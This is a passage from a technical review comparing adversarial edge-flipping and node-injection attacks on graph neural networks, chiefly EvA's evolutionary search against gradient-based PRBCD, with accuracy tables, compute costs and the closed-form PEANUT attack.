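| PubMed, GAT | 71.3 / 69.2 | 59.7 / 52.2 | 49.9 / 33.6 | 35.9 / 24.2 |
| PubMed, APPNP | 75.5 / 73.9 | 65.1 / 57.1 | 57.2 / 47.0 | 45.8 / 41.9 |
| PubMed, GPRGNN | 74.4 / 72.0 | 64.5 / 56.0 | 56.2 / 51.5 | 45.8 / 42.4 |

*EvA* reports an average additional drop of about 11% compared with the best earlier attack, which appears to mean percentage points. The version published at ICLR 2026 repeats this figure. Across these twelve combinations and all six budgets in the paper, which include 2% and 15%, the average lead over PRBCD is 10.4 points. GAT accounts for a large part of this lead, and the average without it is 8.6 points.

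The lead also depends on the budget, averaging about 2 points at 1%, 10 at 5% and 15 at both 10% and 20%. On Citeseer with a 1% budget, it is at most 1.2 points for three of the four models, which is less than the variation between splits. For the GCN on Cora ML, PRBCD did about three quarters as much damage as EvA at a 1% budget, but only about half as much at 5%.

PRBCD also overestimates the robustness of models trained to resist it. With a 10% budget on Cora ML, a GCN trained this way kept 64.1% accuracy under PRBCD and 49.1% under EvA. GPRGNN kept 65.1% and 56.9%. The training still helped under EvA, the stronger attack, where it raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 14.7 points, compared with 7.2 points under PRBCD.

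The two attacks also choose different targets. With a 10% budget, both spend most of their flips on nodes with few neighbours, but EvA spends more than PRBCD on nodes with many neighbours or large margins. This suggests a weakness in the usual strategy of attacking the apparently easiest nodes first. PGA, which uses that strategy, lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora ML only to 64.6% in the same experiments, compared with 58.5% for PRBCD. However, PGA computed its flips on a substitute model, so the comparison is not equal.

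### Where the lead disappears

EvA is not always the stronger attack. The next table shows four results for a GCN in which a gradient-based attack did better.

| Setting | Budget | Gradient-based attack | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, transductive | 20% | PRBCD, 56.1% | 57.4% |
| PubMed, local limits | 10% | LR-BCD, 60.2% | 61.5% |
| PubMed, local limits | 20% | LR-BCD, 54.1% | 60.5% |
| arXiv, target nodes not divided into groups | 1% | PRBCD, 66.3% | 66.9% |

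(The caption for the arXiv result names Cora ML, but the text and the other tables show that it belongs to arXiv.)

The results under local limits matter most, because these limits rule out extreme rewiring. EvA enforces them by keeping the flips that occur most often among its current candidates and removing others that would exceed a node's limit. With a 10% budget and a GCN, EvA's lead on Cora ML shrinks from 16.5 points over PRBCD without local limits to 8.3 over LR-BCD with them. On Citeseer the lead shrinks from 16.0 points to 3.7, and on PubMed EvA does slightly worse than LR-BCD under local limits.

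Much of EvA's additional damage may depend on heavy changes to individual nodes, although even without the limits, EvA breaks the local budget at fewer nodes than PRBCD does. The limits may instead interfere with the search. The paper gives this explanation for a simpler version on PubMed, where removing many flips from a candidate and replacing them at random adds too much noise. Either way, LR-BCD reduces accuracy more than EvA does on PubMed, so EvA did not find the strongest permitted attack there.

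### What the search costs

With 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds, EvA evaluates about 512,000 attacked graphs. PRBCD takes 600 steps, each with one forward and one backward run of the model. The running times differ by much less, because EvA joins many candidate graphs into one large disconnected graph and runs the model on all of them together. Running fewer at once saves memory but takes longer.

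On PubMed, the two attacks performed about equally well when each had less than a minute on an Nvidia H100. EvA kept improving with more time and memory, in tests of up to about four minutes and 30 GB. The paper describes EvA's memory use as linear in the budget, but this covers only the lists of flips, and running the model on many graphs at once takes far more memory.

PRBCD, by contrast, did not improve noticeably on PubMed when the researchers increased its block size from 500,000 to 4 million pairs and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. (The text gives the smallest block as 500, but the labels in the figure start at 0.5 million.) A lack of computing time is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the test varied only the block size and the number of steps. With as many model runs as EvA uses, an attacker could restart PRBCD hundreds of times with different random blocks or step sizes and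 keep the best result.

EvA also searches a smaller space than PRBCD. It considers only pairs of nodes that include a target, which make up 19% of all pairs if 10% of the nodes are targets. Standard PRBCD draws its blocks from all pairs. Restricting it to the same pairs would help to show how much of EvA's lead comes from evolutionary search and how much from the smaller search space.

Dividing the targets into groups gives some evidence that EvA without groups can fall short of the strongest possible attack. On arXiv, ungrouped EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.5% to only 65.2% with a 5% budget and 63.5% with a 10% budget. The grouped attack described earlier, with 98 groups of about 500 test papers each, lowered it to 51.6% and 47.6%.

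Dividing the attack also helped PRBCD, which did more damage with blocks of 3 million pairs than it did undivided with blocks of 10 million. EvA remained ahead, but by less than in the undivided comparison. Part of PRBCD's gain may come from extra computation, since it ran for 500 steps on every group, or 49,000 in total.

### What gradient methods keep in their favour

Gradient-based attacks make far better use of each model run than EvA, which needs a very large number of runs. The paper acknowledges that needing so many may be unrealistic in some attacks. EvA doesn't need the model's weights, but an attacker who has to send every candidate to someone else's system would need hundreds of thousands of queries. The attacker would also need the true labels of the target nodes, or good guesses at them, to measure accuracy.

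In local attacks on Cora ML, PRBCD also succeeded more often than EvA when the budget was one edge flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. This fits the idea that gradients are good at ranking single flips but less good at finding combinations.

Adversarial training needs a new attack at every training step, so an attack's speed matters more there than a small gain in strength. EvA is a stronger attack than PRBCD, but training with it was not clearly better. Under EvA at a 10% budget, a GCN had 50.0% accuracy after training with EvA and 49.1% after training with PRBCD. For GPRGNN, training with PRBCD gave the better result, 56.9% against 54.7%.

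Researchers still use PRBCD as a standard test. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes both the ordinary attack and an adaptive version for defended models. A defender with enough computing time could run both PRBCD and EvA, using PRBCD's final flips as one of EvA's starting candidates. Because EvA keeps its best candidates, the result would be at least as strong as PRBCD's on the same graph. *EvA* suggests combining gradient and evolutionary search but leaves it to future work.

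### PEANUT and a different attacker

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, also avoid gradients, but their attacker cannot change existing edges. The attacker adds new nodes and links them to existing ones, as someone might create fake accounts on a social network. The attack needs a single query to the model and no search.

It starts from a simplified two-layer GCN with no non-linear function between the layers. Let H hold the scores that this model computes from each node's own features, and let B hold the weights of the links between existing and new nodes. If the new nodes have features of zero, the change in the existing nodes' outputs is

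BBᵀH

Information passes from the existing nodes to the new ones and back again, which accounts for the two factors of B. The attacker wants to make the squared size of this change as large as possible while the squared weights in B sum to at most Δ². (Here Δ limits weights, not a number of flips.) The exact solution is

B = Δuvᵀ

where u is the leading eigenvector of HHᵀ and v is any vector of length 1. An attacker who cannot see H uses the model's outputs in its place, which gives up the guarantee that the solution is the best one.

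The strongest attack on this simplified problem therefore has a formula, but it maximises the change in the outputs rather than the number of errors. A large change need not cause many errors, and Kohli and Sikdar note that the attack has no control over which nodes the change affects. The solution also uses fractional link weights, and its derivation keeps the existing normalised edge weights fixed, although new links to a GCN's nodes would alter their degrees. PEANUT's results therefore cannot be ranked against those for PRBCD or EvA at the same Δ, and its formula gives no bound on what an attacker could do by flipping existing edges.
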